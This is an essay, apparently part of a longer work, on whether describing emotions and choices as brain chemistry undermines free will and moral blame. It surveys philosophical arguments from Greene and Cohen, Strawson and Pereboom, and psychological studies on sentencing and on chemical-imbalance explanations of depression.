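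Sapolsky says he would accept free will if someone showed him a neuron that was "a causeless cause," whose activity did not depend on its past. Such a neuron would not give anyone free will. *Robert Sapolsky is simply not talking about compatibilism* compares its activity to random noise inside the skull and argues that it would be evidence of a malfunction. Sapolsky himself denies that quantum randomness could make people free, so nothing could pass his test.

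### Greene and Cohen on Mr Puppet

Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen make a better argument in *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything* (2004). They accept Morse's point that legal responsibility depends only on whether a defendant was capable of acting rationally, and that neuroscience is unlikely to show that people in general lack this capacity. But they think most people care about something else, which people express by asking whether it was really *him* or only his upbringing, genes or brain.

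To show this, they imagine a criminal called Mr Puppet. Scientists selected all his genes and scripted every important event in his childhood so that he would grow up to be a criminal. He commits a murder during a drug deal. At the trial, the lead scientist testifies that the method has worked for 95% of the people he has designed. As far as anyone can tell, Mr Puppet is as rational as any other murderer, so the law would hold him fully responsible. Greene and Cohen think this is unfair, because his beliefs and desires came from forces beyond his control. They add that the same is true of everyone, and that it makes no difference that nobody planned our beliefs and desires. Randomness wouldn't make us responsible either, since a decision that depended on chance subatomic events would be no more up to the person.

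Greene and Cohen predict that neuroscience will make the physical causes of our choices vivid. They imagine a scanner that tracks every neuron, and a person watching a film of her own brain as she chose between soup and salad. If jurors who had grown up with such films tried a man who killed his wife in a jealous rage, Greene and Cohen think the jurors would see no point in asking whether he killed her or his uncontrollable anger did. They would still punish him to deter others and protect the public, but not to give him what he deserved.

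This argument targets what philosophers call *basic desert*. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people are responsible in this sense if they deserve praise or blame regardless of any good it might do. Greene and Cohen can therefore keep prisons and most legal excuses, including insanity, because threatening people who cannot respond to threats does no good.

### The same argument against calm decisions

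Calm choices have physical causes too. A woman who spends a year planning to defraud her employer has genes, hormones and a childhood she did not choose. If those facts excuse a man who shouts at a waiter in anger, they excuse her as well.

If having a physical cause removed responsibility, it would do so for everything we do, so the argument can't be used to treat anger as a special excuse. The argument would also take away the credit for a carefully considered act of kindness.

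Solomon recognized this in a 1973 footnote that set the free will problem aside. He wanted to put emotions in the same category as actions, even if some further argument showed that people do not choose their actions freely.

Sapolsky's comparison with the storm also depends on the idea that emotions can be reasonable or unreasonable, which is incompatible with the slogan that they are just chemical reactions. When he calls hatred of a criminal absurd, he is criticising the emotion for not fitting its object. If emotions could not be reasonable or unreasonable, hatred of a murderer could no more be absurd than digestion could.

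### Churchland on being in and out of control

Most philosophers who write about free will are *compatibilists*, who think that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. They say that whether a cause excuses someone depends on the kind of cause.

In *Feeling Reasons*, the philosopher Patricia Churchland starts from Hume's argument that responsibility requires causes. Suppose a man climbs onto his roof because the rain is coming in and he wants to fix the shingles. His beliefs and desires caused him to climb, which is why the decision was his. If he had found himself climbing for no reason, we would doubt his sanity.

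She does not think an excuse depends simply on whether the cause lies inside the person, because the involuntary movements of someone with Huntington's disease start in his own brain. Introspection doesn't settle the matter either, because people can't always tell what moved them. In one experiment, shoppers chose between identical pairs of tights and explained their choice by colour or sheerness, when they had mostly just taken the pair on the right. Nor does it help to ask whether someone would have acted differently if the causes had been different, because that is true of everybody. A man with Tourette's syndrome and a member of parliament may both shout "idiot, idiot, idiot," and each would have kept quiet if his brain had been in another state.

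Churchland thinks that control is a matter of degree. A person usually has more control over changing the television channel than over whom he marries, and even less over turning off the alarm clock. People who mostly make sensible decisions about their short-term and long-term interests are at one end of the scale, and people with severe compulsions are at the other. She expects neuroscientists to find differences between the brains of these two groups, including in chemicals such as serotonin. Drugs that act on serotonin can give some patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder more control over what they do.

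Churchland thinks a person's chemistry can give them control as well as take it away. Contrary to the usual view of emotion, she thinks people without normal feelings have less control, and she cites Damasio's patients and SM, the woman without a working amygdala. SM can tell that a simple situation is dangerous but is poor at detecting menace in a complicated social one.

Churchland defends holding people responsible on practical grounds. Children learn to live with others partly by feeling approval and disapproval, and societies work better when adults expect to answer for what they do. But Greene and Cohen could accept this, since they also favour blame that does some good. Churchland explains why we should treat the angry man differently from a man having a seizure, but not why the angry man deserves to suffer.

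### Strawson on resentment

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson gave a different answer in his lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). He argued that when people hold each other responsible, they are mostly responding emotionally to one another's attitudes. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent him only in the second case. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings *reactive attitudes*.

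People drop attitudes such as resentment for two kinds of reason. They may learn that the person meant no harm, perhaps because somebody pushed him. Or he may be a small child or severely mentally ill, so they think about how to manage or treat him instead. Strawson pointed out that determinism would not make either reason apply to everyone. It does not imply that nobody ever acts out of contempt, or that every adult is severely mentally ill.

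He also doubted that people could give up reactive attitudes altogether, because these attitudes are part of ordinary friendship and love. He thought that if we could choose, we should decide by asking how human life would be better or worse without them, and that the truth of determinism would not settle the question.

On Strawson's account, emotions are part of what responsibility is. When Beth resents Clare for enjoying Beth's failure, she is already treating Clare as responsible. This makes it hard to argue against blame on the grounds that emotions are physical, because blame consists largely of emotions that may or may not fit what someone did.

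Greene and Cohen reply with an analogy from physics. People can find their way around a supermarket as if space were flat, and perhaps they cannot help seeing it that way, but engineers launching a spacecraft have to account for its curvature. Similarly, resentment may be unavoidable among friends, but legislators and judges can set it aside when deciding whether to execute someone. This is a good reply to the claim that we cannot help blaming people, but it is weaker against Strawson's other claim, that resentment responds to ill will, since a person can bear ill will whatever caused it.

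### Fischer and Ravizza on responding to reasons

Fischer developed a more detailed compatibilist theory with Mark Ravizza in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that a person is responsible for an act if it came from a process that is his own and is moderately *reasons-responsive*.

Suppose a driver gets out of his car and punches a cyclist who has scratched it. To apply the theory, we imagine the same process going on in the driver when the reasons are different, for example if the cyclist had been a child or a police officer had been watching. Fischer and Ravizza require him to recognise reasons to stop, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense across such cases. But they require only that he would have acted on a sufficient reason in at least one case.

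A deterministic process can meet these conditions. A chess program may always make the same move in the same position and still make a different move when its opponent's queen is somewhere else. Likewise, the driver may have been bound to throw the punch in exactly those circumstances and still have been responding to reasons, however badly.

Fischer denies that the driver must have been able to do otherwise to be responsible. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended the same view in 1969 with examples like this one. A neuroscientist has secretly put a device in the driver's brain that will make him punch the cyclist if he is about to hold back. The driver doesn't hesitate, so the device never switches on. He could not have avoided throwing the punch, but he threw it for his own reasons, and the device seems irrelevant to whether we should blame him.

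The theory can excuse some emotional acts without excusing them all. A man in a blind panic may be unable to take in any reason to stop, while a man who plans his revenge for a month has taken in many. But Alfred Mele pointed out that the theory's condition about acting on reasons is very weak. He imagined an agoraphobic so afraid of going out that only a fire would make him leave his house. The agoraphobic would act on one reason, so he seems to meet the condition, but most people would not blame him for missing a wedding next door.

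### Bypassing

When a doctor taps a man's knee, his leg kicks regardless of what he thinks. If he later kicks a door because his landlord has locked him out, that movement has physical causes too, but he would not have kicked the door if he had believed it was open. The lockout leads to the kick by way of his beliefs, desires and reasoning, which the tap on the knee *bypasses*.

Nahmias suspects that people who find determinism threatening often confuse it with bypassing. Determinism implies that earlier events were enough to make the man kick the door. His belief about the landlord could still have made a difference, because it may be one of the steps by which those events produced the kick. If everything he did were bound to happen whatever he thought, he would always be in the position of the man on the doctor's table. Sapolsky seems to accept something like this, since Fischer reads him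 as holding that people are not really agents and that things just happen to them.

The exclusion argument is the most serious attempt to show that the brain leaves a person's reasons no part in causing what they do, and it faces the replies already described. Greene and Cohen's argument does not depend on it. They insist that there is no "him" apart from the man's brain, but that claim can also support blaming the jealous killer, who then has no better excuse for the killing than Brian had for watching his film.

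Some psychologists think experiments show that, in practice, conscious decisions don't cause people's actions. In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to move a hand whenever they felt like it, and detected a build-up of electrical activity in the brain before the participants said they were aware of intending to move. But the participants had no reason to move at one moment instead of another, so the results are weak evidence about decisions people make for reasons, such as whether to leave a marriage. The early activity may also be part of making the decision, or a random fluctuation that helps to set off a movement. A person may become aware of a decision slightly after making it and still have made it for her own reasons.

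### The manipulation argument

The best reply to compatibilists accepts that physical causes don't bypass people's reasoning. The American philosopher Derk Pereboom made this reply in 2001 with four stories about Professor Plum, who kills a woman named White for selfish reasons. In each story, Plum reasons normally and meets the conditions that compatibilists propose for responsibility.

1. Neuroscientists control Plum's brain directly, producing the selfish reasoning that leads to the murder.
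2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life so that he would usually reason selfishly.
3. Plum's family and community trained him so strictly as a child that he came to reason this way.
4. Plum grew up normally in a world where determinism is true.

Pereboom thinks that Plum is clearly not responsible in the first story, and that no difference between one story and the next is big enough to make him responsible. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth story, which is like our own lives if determinism is true.

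Some compatibilists, such as Michael McKenna, deny that manipulation always excuses people. They begin with the fourth story, where they think an ordinary murderer may well be responsible, and work backwards to the earlier ones. The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a similar view of two women, one who became a good person in the usual way and another brainwashed into being exactly like her. He thought the second was equally free if she really was just as rational and open-minded. Greene and Cohen agree about the two women, but they say that the more they learn about Mr Puppet's life, the less they want to punish him for its own sake.

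Other compatibilists look for a difference between the stories. Fischer and Ravizza can say that the process in the first story isn't Plum's own, because the neuroscientists keep running it. This reply doesn't help much with Mr Puppet, who developed his character by growing up, as everyone does.

Nahmias replies that a manipulated person's decision has its source in someone else. Mr Puppet's designers wanted him to become a criminal. If he had shown signs of becoming a kind man, they could have changed his teachers or friends to prevent it. Their intention would have led to the crime in a wide range of circumstances, so Nahmias counts it as the main cause. Nothing in an ordinary murderer's distant past steers him towards murder in this way, and he might have turned out differently without one bad teacher.

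This difference may not be the one that matters. Pereboom replaces the neuroscientists with a machine that formed by accident and has the same effects on Plum's brain. Nobody intends anything in this version, yet Plum still seems to have an excuse. A compatibilist can reply that Plum is excused because the machine interferes with his reasoning from moment to moment, but this is harder to argue if the machine acted only once, before he was born.

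Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, found that manipulation lowered people's judgements of responsibility most when it bypassed the victim's own mental states. Pereboom's first story may therefore be persuasive partly because it suggests bypassing, even though he describes Plum as reasoning normally. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago works through Othello's own reasoning. He makes Othello jealous by giving him false evidence that his wife is unfaithful, and Othello kills her. Few people excuse Othello completely, although Iago planned the jealousy. But Iago, unlike Mr Puppet's designers, did not create the character of the man he manipulated.

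### Recent exchanges with Sapolsky

Sapolsky and Dennett debated free will in public after *Determined* came out. How To Academy, which organised *Daniel Dennett v Robert Sapolsky*, summarises Sapolsky's view as being that punishing people for antisocial behaviour makes no more sense than scolding a car for breaking down. The comparison works as an argument against basic desert, but it hides a difference that compatibilists care about, which is that a scolding might change how a person behaves but has no effect on a car.

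The historian Jessica Riskin criticized Sapolsky's book in the *New York Review of Books*, arguing that free will is a philosophical question that science cannot settle. In a letter printed as *Half-Cups Runneth Over*, Sapolsky restated his view that contemporary science shows free will to be a myth. The philosopher Kieran Setiya (2025), in his newsletter post *Reader's Digest*, thought Riskin had missed the main issue. He argued that philosophers first want to know whether determinism is compatible with freedom, and that by not asking this, Riskin implied that if Sapolsky is right about determinism, he is right about free will.

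In July 2025 the journal *Teorema* published *Book symposium on Robert Sapolsky's Determined* (2025), guest-edited by Jesús Zamora Bonilla. One of the commentaries, *Undetermined* (2025), starts from the premise that people do things for reasons, and opposes Sapolsky's claim that they have "no shred of agency." Another contributor argued that Sapolsky gives no good reason to doubt either compatibilist freedom or the kind that requires determinism to be false. Sapolsky answered his five critics in *In defense of our lives as biological machines* (2025).

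The critics are right that evidence for determinism does not by itself count against compatibilism. Sapolsky's side still has the manipulation argument, which does not depend on any discovery about the brain, and no reply to it has persuaded most sceptics. Fischer objects that, on the sceptics' view, a mass murderer who had sincerely reformed could go free at once, which he thinks is unacceptable. A sceptic can answer that early release would weaken the deterrent, but if it would not, she has to accept his release.

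Nahmias defends a more limited kind of desert. He thinks that criminals deserve to understand the harm they have done and to suffer only the pain of remorse, and that nobody could deserve eternal punishment. Greene and Cohen could also want the jealous killer to understand the harm he did and feel remorse, because it would make him less dangerous, but they would deny that he deserved it.

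## What happens when people are told that feelings are chemistry?

Psychologists can test Greene and Cohen's prediction that people who can picture the physical causes of behaviour will lose interest in giving wrongdoers what they deserve. Since about 2005, researchers have given people physical or psychological explanations of similar behaviour and compared their judgements. Most of these experiments are about decisions, crimes or depression rather than ordinary anger, so they are only indirect evidence about the slogan. They show what people infer from a physical explanation, but they do not test whether the inference is sound. Morse would say that excusing a thief because neurons caused the theft is a mistake, even if most people did it.

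### Chemical and psychological descriptions of a decision

Nahmias suspected that descriptions of brain chemistry threaten people's belief in free will more than determinism does. He and his colleagues first tested determinism without mentioning brain chemistry. *Surveying Freedom* (Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2005) asked students to imagine a supercomputer that knows every law of nature and the complete state of the world. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, the computer predicts that he will rob a bank at a particular time, and he does. In one group, 76% said Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will, and in another, 83% said he was to blame. However, most students thought such a computer was impossible, and some may not have managed to set that belief aside.

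In *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*, Nahmias (2006) then had students read about the Ertans, who live on another planet and look and behave much like us. Half the students read that neuroscientists had found that chemical reactions and neurological processes in the brain completely cause everything Ertans decide and do. The other half read that psychologists had found that Ertans' thoughts, desires and plans completely cause their decisions and actions. In both versions, earlier events completely caused these brain processes or mental states. Nahmias analysed the answers of 49 students who had never taken a college philosophy course and who passed a comprehension check.

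| Students who said that Ertans… | Chemical description | Psychological description |
|---|---|---|
| can act of their own free will | 18% (4 of 22) | 72% (18 of 25) |
| deserve credit or blame | 19% (4 of 21) | 77% (17 of 22) |

The gap is very large, though each percentage comes from about two dozen students. About a third of those who read the chemical version failed the check, and roughly three-quarters of these students said the Ertans were free and responsible. They often explained that Ertans are like us, and that brain chemistry and genes can't account for everything we do. Including everyone who failed the check would roughly double the 18%, but it would still be far below 72%.

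Nahmias thinks the chemical version makes readers imagine that brain processes bypass the Ertans' thoughts. He admits that it may instead help readers grasp the determinism, while readers of the psychological version tacitly assume that Ertans are free to choose which desires to have.

Nahmias reports in *Is Free Will an Illusion?* that he, Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran found the same pattern in 2007. Most people thought determinism left room for free will and responsibility when the researchers described it in terms of thoughts and desires, but not when they described it in neural and chemical terms. Nahmias also reports that people who think determinism rules out free will have usually confused determinism with bypassing.

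Other researchers disagree with Nahmias about what people think of determinism. Nichols and Knobe found that people overwhelmingly take it to rule out responsibility when the question is abstract, but much less often when the question triggers emotions, for instance by describing a man who kills his wife and children. *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* also reports that people see determinism as incompatible with free will and responsibility. Even if these researchers are right about what most people believe, Nahmias's students still reacted differently to the chemical and psychological versions of the same story.

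People's reactions also depend on how scientists present a finding. In a pilot study, Nahmias gave 152 people a news report about an imaginary experiment in which a brain scanner predicted students' course choices with 70% accuracy. Among those whose headline said neuroscientists had discovered that free will is an illusion, 63% thought the experiment was evidence against free will. Among those whose headline said neuroscientists had discovered how free will works, 16% thought so, and 68% thought it was evidence for free will. The two reports also contained different quotations from the fictional scientist, so the headline alone may not explain the difference.

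### Judging people who behave badly

Monterosso, Royzman and Schwartz (2005), in *Explaining Away Responsibility*, asked college students and suburban residents about people who had done something undesirable. Some descriptions traced the behaviour to a physiological cause, such as a chemical imbalance, and others to an experience, such as having abusive parents. Participants excused people more readily when the cause was physiological. They were also more likely to call the behaviour "automatic" and less likely to think willpower or character was involved.

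The researchers also varied how common the behaviour was among people with the same background, and whether the threat of punishment would deter them. These details affected judgements less than the type of cause did, which is odd if people are judging how much control someone had. Someone who would stop when threatened with punishment can respond to at least one reason, whatever his brain chemistry. And people don't choose abusive parents any more than they choose a chemical imbalance.

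Judges seem more cautious. In *The double-edged sword*, Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012) gave 181 American state trial judges a hypothetical case, based on a real one, about a violent offender. Every version described the man as a psychopath, and half added scientific evidence of a genetic cause (Stanford Law School, *How genetic explanations for violent behavior influence criminal sentencing*, 2012). The average sentence was 13.93 years without this evidence and 12.83 years with it (TIME, *My Brain Made Me Do It*). The evidence had more influence when the defence presented it.

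The reduction of 1.1 years is about 8% of the sentence. According to Science News' *Psychopaths get time off for bad brains*, even the shorter sentence was well above the nine years that people who aren't psychopaths typically get for the same crime, aggravated battery. The judges considered the man dangerous with or without the evidence. The judges answered online about a fictional man, so the experiment may not show what they would do in court.

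### Less prison and more hospital

Lawyers call neurobiological evidence a double-edged sword because it may make an offender seem both less blameworthy and more dangerous. Allen, Vold and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments*, suspected that earlier researchers had missed these opposing effects by asking only about prison. They recruited 330 American adults online to sentence a man who had sexually assaulted a neighbour. Participants could give him up to four years in prison, followed by up to four years of involuntary hospital treatment. They read that he was healthy, that psychologists had diagnosed an impulse control disorder, or that neurologists had found a large tumour in the part of his brain that controls impulses.

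| What participants read | Average prison term | Average time in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No disorder | 2.49 years | 0.46 years |
| Psychological disorder | 1.65 years | 1.65 years |
| Brain tumour | 0.95 years | 1.99 years |

The tumour cut the prison term by more than half, but the man would be confined for 2.94 years in prison and hospital combined, almost the same as the 2.95 years for a healthy man. Participants thought the man with the tumour had less free will and deserved less punishment than the man with the psychological disorder. They did not think he was more dangerous, so fear doesn't explain the extra time in hospital. Allen and colleagues suggest that people may have felt obliged to give him medical care.

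But a tumour, like the schoolteacher's, can be evidence of damaged self-control, not just a physical description of a psychological disorder. The participants who excused the man may therefore have been reasoning much as Morse recommends. To isolate the effect of the word "brain," researchers would need to compare two descriptions of exactly the same impairment.

Other mock trials have produced conflicting results. *Unable or Unwilling to Exercise Self-control?* describes two studies in which brain evidence about an impulsive offender did not change prison sentences, although in one of them it made people less likely to choose the death penalty. Allen and colleagues cite four experiments by another team that together showed no effect on guilty verdicts, and a study in which brain scans made death sentences more likely when the prosecution introduced them. Nearly all of this research is American.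 *Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases* includes only one experiment from another country, Germany, in which judges who saw genetic evidence considered an offender less responsible but were more willing to commit him to a psychiatric hospital.

These experiments are about one offender's brain, whereas Greene and Cohen's prediction was about people learning how everybody's brain works. Four studies that Azim Shariff and colleagues reported in 2014 support the prediction. People with weaker belief in free will were less interested in retribution. Learning about the neural basis of behaviour, from laboratory material or a university course, also reduced support for retribution. Participants who had read such material recommended shorter prison sentences in mock trials.

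Later work gives reasons for doubt. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) found that changing people's general belief in free will had no effect on their moral judgements, but changing how much choice a particular person seemed to have had a strong effect. In 2022 Oliver Genschow and colleagues combined 145 experiments that had tried to change belief in free will. The attempts usually weakened the belief a little, but there was little evidence that this changed what people did or how they judged others. People who blame an angry driver are probably thinking about whether he could have held back, and a lecture on neurons may not change their judgement unless it seems to be about him.

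### The chemical imbalance account of depression

Most people who have heard a chemical explanation of a feeling have heard one about depression. The common explanation is that people are depressed because their brains lack a chemical, usually serotonin, that nerve cells use to signal to one another. Like the slogan, it explains a feeling as chemistry, although depression is a disorder that can last for months, not a single episode of emotion.

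*Where do "chemical imbalance" beliefs come from?* (Schroder, Tovey and colleagues, 2025) traces how the chemical imbalance story spread. Researchers in the 1960s and 1970s compared levels of serotonin and similar chemicals in people with and without depression and did not find the simple deficiency they were looking for. The phrase "chemical imbalance" was still uncommon in books then, and became popular only after drug companies introduced Prozac and similar antidepressants in the 1980s and advertised them as correcting an imbalance. Psychiatrists were also changing their ideas in that decade. *Rethinking Depression* gives the example of Nancy Andreasen's 1984 book *The Broken Brain*, which announced a biological revolution in psychiatry.

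In 2022 the British psychiatrist Joanna Moncrieff and her colleagues published an *umbrella review* (a review of earlier reviews) on serotonin and depression. They examined research on serotonin levels, the receptors that respond to serotonin and the genes that affect it, and found no consistent evidence that low serotonin causes depression. Many patients were shocked, and some said that advertisers and their own doctors had deceived them.

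Some leading psychiatrists called the review "much ado about nothing," saying that psychiatry had never seriously held the simple theory. But Schroder and colleagues cite a survey in which 90% of social workers had used that explanation with patients. In 2023 Sameer Jauhar and many other researchers argued instead that serotonin is involved in depression and that the review had mishandled the evidence. For example, some people who have recovered from depression become low again when researchers temporarily reduce their supply of tryptophan, which the body uses to make serotonin.

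Serotonin could play some part in depression even though depression is not a serotonin deficiency. The review doesn't show that antidepressants are ineffective, since aspirin relieves headaches that aren't caused by a lack of aspirin. Nor does it refute the claim that emotions are physical, because an episode of despair could still be some other process in the brain.

Schroder and colleagues also surveyed students at three American universities in the months after the review appeared. Of the 1,755 who passed an attention check, 73% had heard of the chemical imbalance explanation. About 40% of those who had heard of it gave it one of the top two ratings on a four-point scale as a reason for depression. Most had heard it in class, online or through friends, but only hearing it from a doctor, therapist or other health worker predicted believing it, even after the researchers accounted for symptoms,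 diagnosis and treatment. This is a correlation, and students who already believed the explanation may be more likely to remember a doctor giving it.

### Telling people that their own depression is chemical

*Effects of a chemical imbalance causal explanation on individuals' perceptions* (Kemp, Lickel and Deacon, 2014) tested how the explanation affects people who have been depressed themselves. The researchers recruited 91 adults, according to The Creativity Post's *What Causes Depression?* In the procedure quoted in Bet On It's *Hopeless Excuses*, a research assistant in a lab coat swabbed the inside of each person's cheek for a fake "Rapid Depression Test" and returned ten minutes later with the results. At random, some people saw a graph showing that their serotonin was very low and were told that this had caused their depression. The others saw normal levels and were told that a chemical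 imbalance had not caused it.

People who believed they had an imbalance did not blame themselves less. They were more pessimistic about recovering and less confident that they could improve a bad mood themselves. They also considered drugs more credible and effective than psychotherapy, although Schroder and colleagues say the two work about equally well for most cases of depression. This loss of confidence could be harmful, because people who expect to have no control over a mood have little reason to try reappraisal or therapy.

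One weakness of the experiment is that the comparison group also received news about their brains. Learning that nothing was chemically wrong may have cheered them up, which could explain part of the difference between the groups. The blogger at Bet On It, who is sceptical about the whole idea of mental illness, concedes that none of the effects was huge. He suspects that years of sincere belief would do more damage than one fake test, but the experiment could not show this.

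*Genetic testing for susceptibility to major depressive disorder* describes a study of people seeking hospital treatment for depression. Among patients with more severe symptoms, those who already attributed depression to biology expected slightly less from treatment. The review concludes, however, that most studies support teaching people what a genetic risk does and doesn't mean, because this reduces their pessimism.

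### Blame, danger and pessimism

In 2013 Erlend Kvaale, Nick Haslam and William Gottdiener published two meta-analyses of how the public reacts to biological explanations of mental disorders. One combined 28 experimental studies, and the other combined 25 studies that measured people's existing beliefs. Both found that biological explanations go with less blame for people with these disorders but a stronger impression that they are dangerous. In the experiments, the explanations also made people more pessimistic about recovery.

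Many of those explanations were genetic. Loughman and Haslam (2018), in *Neuroscientific explanations and the stigma of mental disorder*, looked only at explanations that mention the brain or its chemistry, which are closer to the slogan. They found seven experiments, including Aspinwall's and Kemp's. The table gives the average difference, in standard deviations, between people given a brain explanation and people given a psychological or social one. A positive number means a stronger reaction to the brain explanation.

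| Reaction to the person with the disorder | Experiments | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | 4 | −0.24 | −0.73 to 0.26 |
| Wish to keep a distance | 3 | 0.22 | 0.01 to 0.43 |
| Seeing the person as dangerous | 4 | 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.47 |
| Pessimism about recovery | 5 | 0.32 | 0.06 to 0.59 |

The effects are small. The most reliable is the effect on pessimism, but even its interval runs from almost nothing to medium-sized. For blame, the experiments are compatible with a substantial reduction, no change, or a small increase. Loughman and Haslam point out that a shortage of experiments can't fully explain the lack of a clear effect on blame, because eight or nine studies of existing beliefs also found no link between brain explanations and blame. The effect on perceived danger is less consistent than the table suggests, since Allen's participants thought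 the man with a treatable tumour was less dangerous than the man with a treatable psychological disorder.

Haslam and Kvaale explain the mixture by proposing that people draw two conclusions from a biological cause. One is that the person cannot control the problem, which reduces blame. The other is that the person has a hidden and permanent defect that sets them apart, which makes recovery seem unlikely and contact unattractive. Loughman and Haslam also consider a simpler explanation, in which the belief about control accounts for more of the mixture. If a neighbour cannot control what he does, it is unfair to blame him, but it is also hard to predict what he will do next.

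If the simpler explanation is right, a man who tells his wife that his rages are only chemistry is asking her to blame him less, but he is giving her a reason to fear him more. If she believes him, she also loses a reason to expect that talking to him will help.

### A broken brain or a working alarm

Recent experiments suggest that people may react more to the idea of a malfunction than to biology. Petrova (2026), in *New study shows the “chemical imbalance” theory of depression may hinder patient*, describes three online experiments by Elizabeth Kneeland and her colleagues. In the first, 296 adults read about Alex, a young woman with depression, whose brain scan showed an overactive amygdala. One group read that her amygdala was malfunctioning, and the other read that it was working as it should by signalling that her needs were not being met. The second experiment, with 279 adults, made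 the same comparison for low serotonin.

Everyone in these two experiments received a physical explanation. Those who read that Alex's brain was working properly still thought she had more control over her depression than those who read about a malfunction, and in the first experiment they also thought she was more likely to recover. A third experiment, with 148 adults, compared biological causes with circumstances such as grief for a friend. Describing depression as a useful signal made people more hopeful in both cases. In all three experiments, Kneeland and her colleagues found that people thought medication was more likely to help when they read about a malfunction.

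An earlier trial had similar results. In *Framing Depression As a Signal Promotes Positive Impacts on Offset Efficacy*, Schroder, Devendorf and Zikmund-Fisher (2022) randomly assigned 877 people to different messages. According to Psychiatry at the Margins' *The impact of framing depression as a functional signal*, one set of videos presented depression as a disease like cancer or diabetes, and the other presented it as a signal that something in the person's life needs attention. The signal message reduced stigma and made people more confident that they could overcome depression.

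However, Kneeland's participants also blamed Alex more when they read that her brain was working properly. Judgements of control and blame seem to be linked, so an explanation that gives a patient back some control may also make her seem more to blame. Psychotherapists try to avoid this by telling patients that their distress is an understandable response to hardship and that they can still do something about it.

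The signal account may not be true of every depression. On Prinz's theory of fear, an alarm can be faulty, and some people become severely depressed when nothing in their lives seems to explain it. Kneeland's participants found the malfunction account slightly more believable, which the researchers attributed to decades of advertising. The participants were also reading a short story about a stranger, and nobody yet knows whether a patient who hears either account from her own doctor will still believe it a year later.
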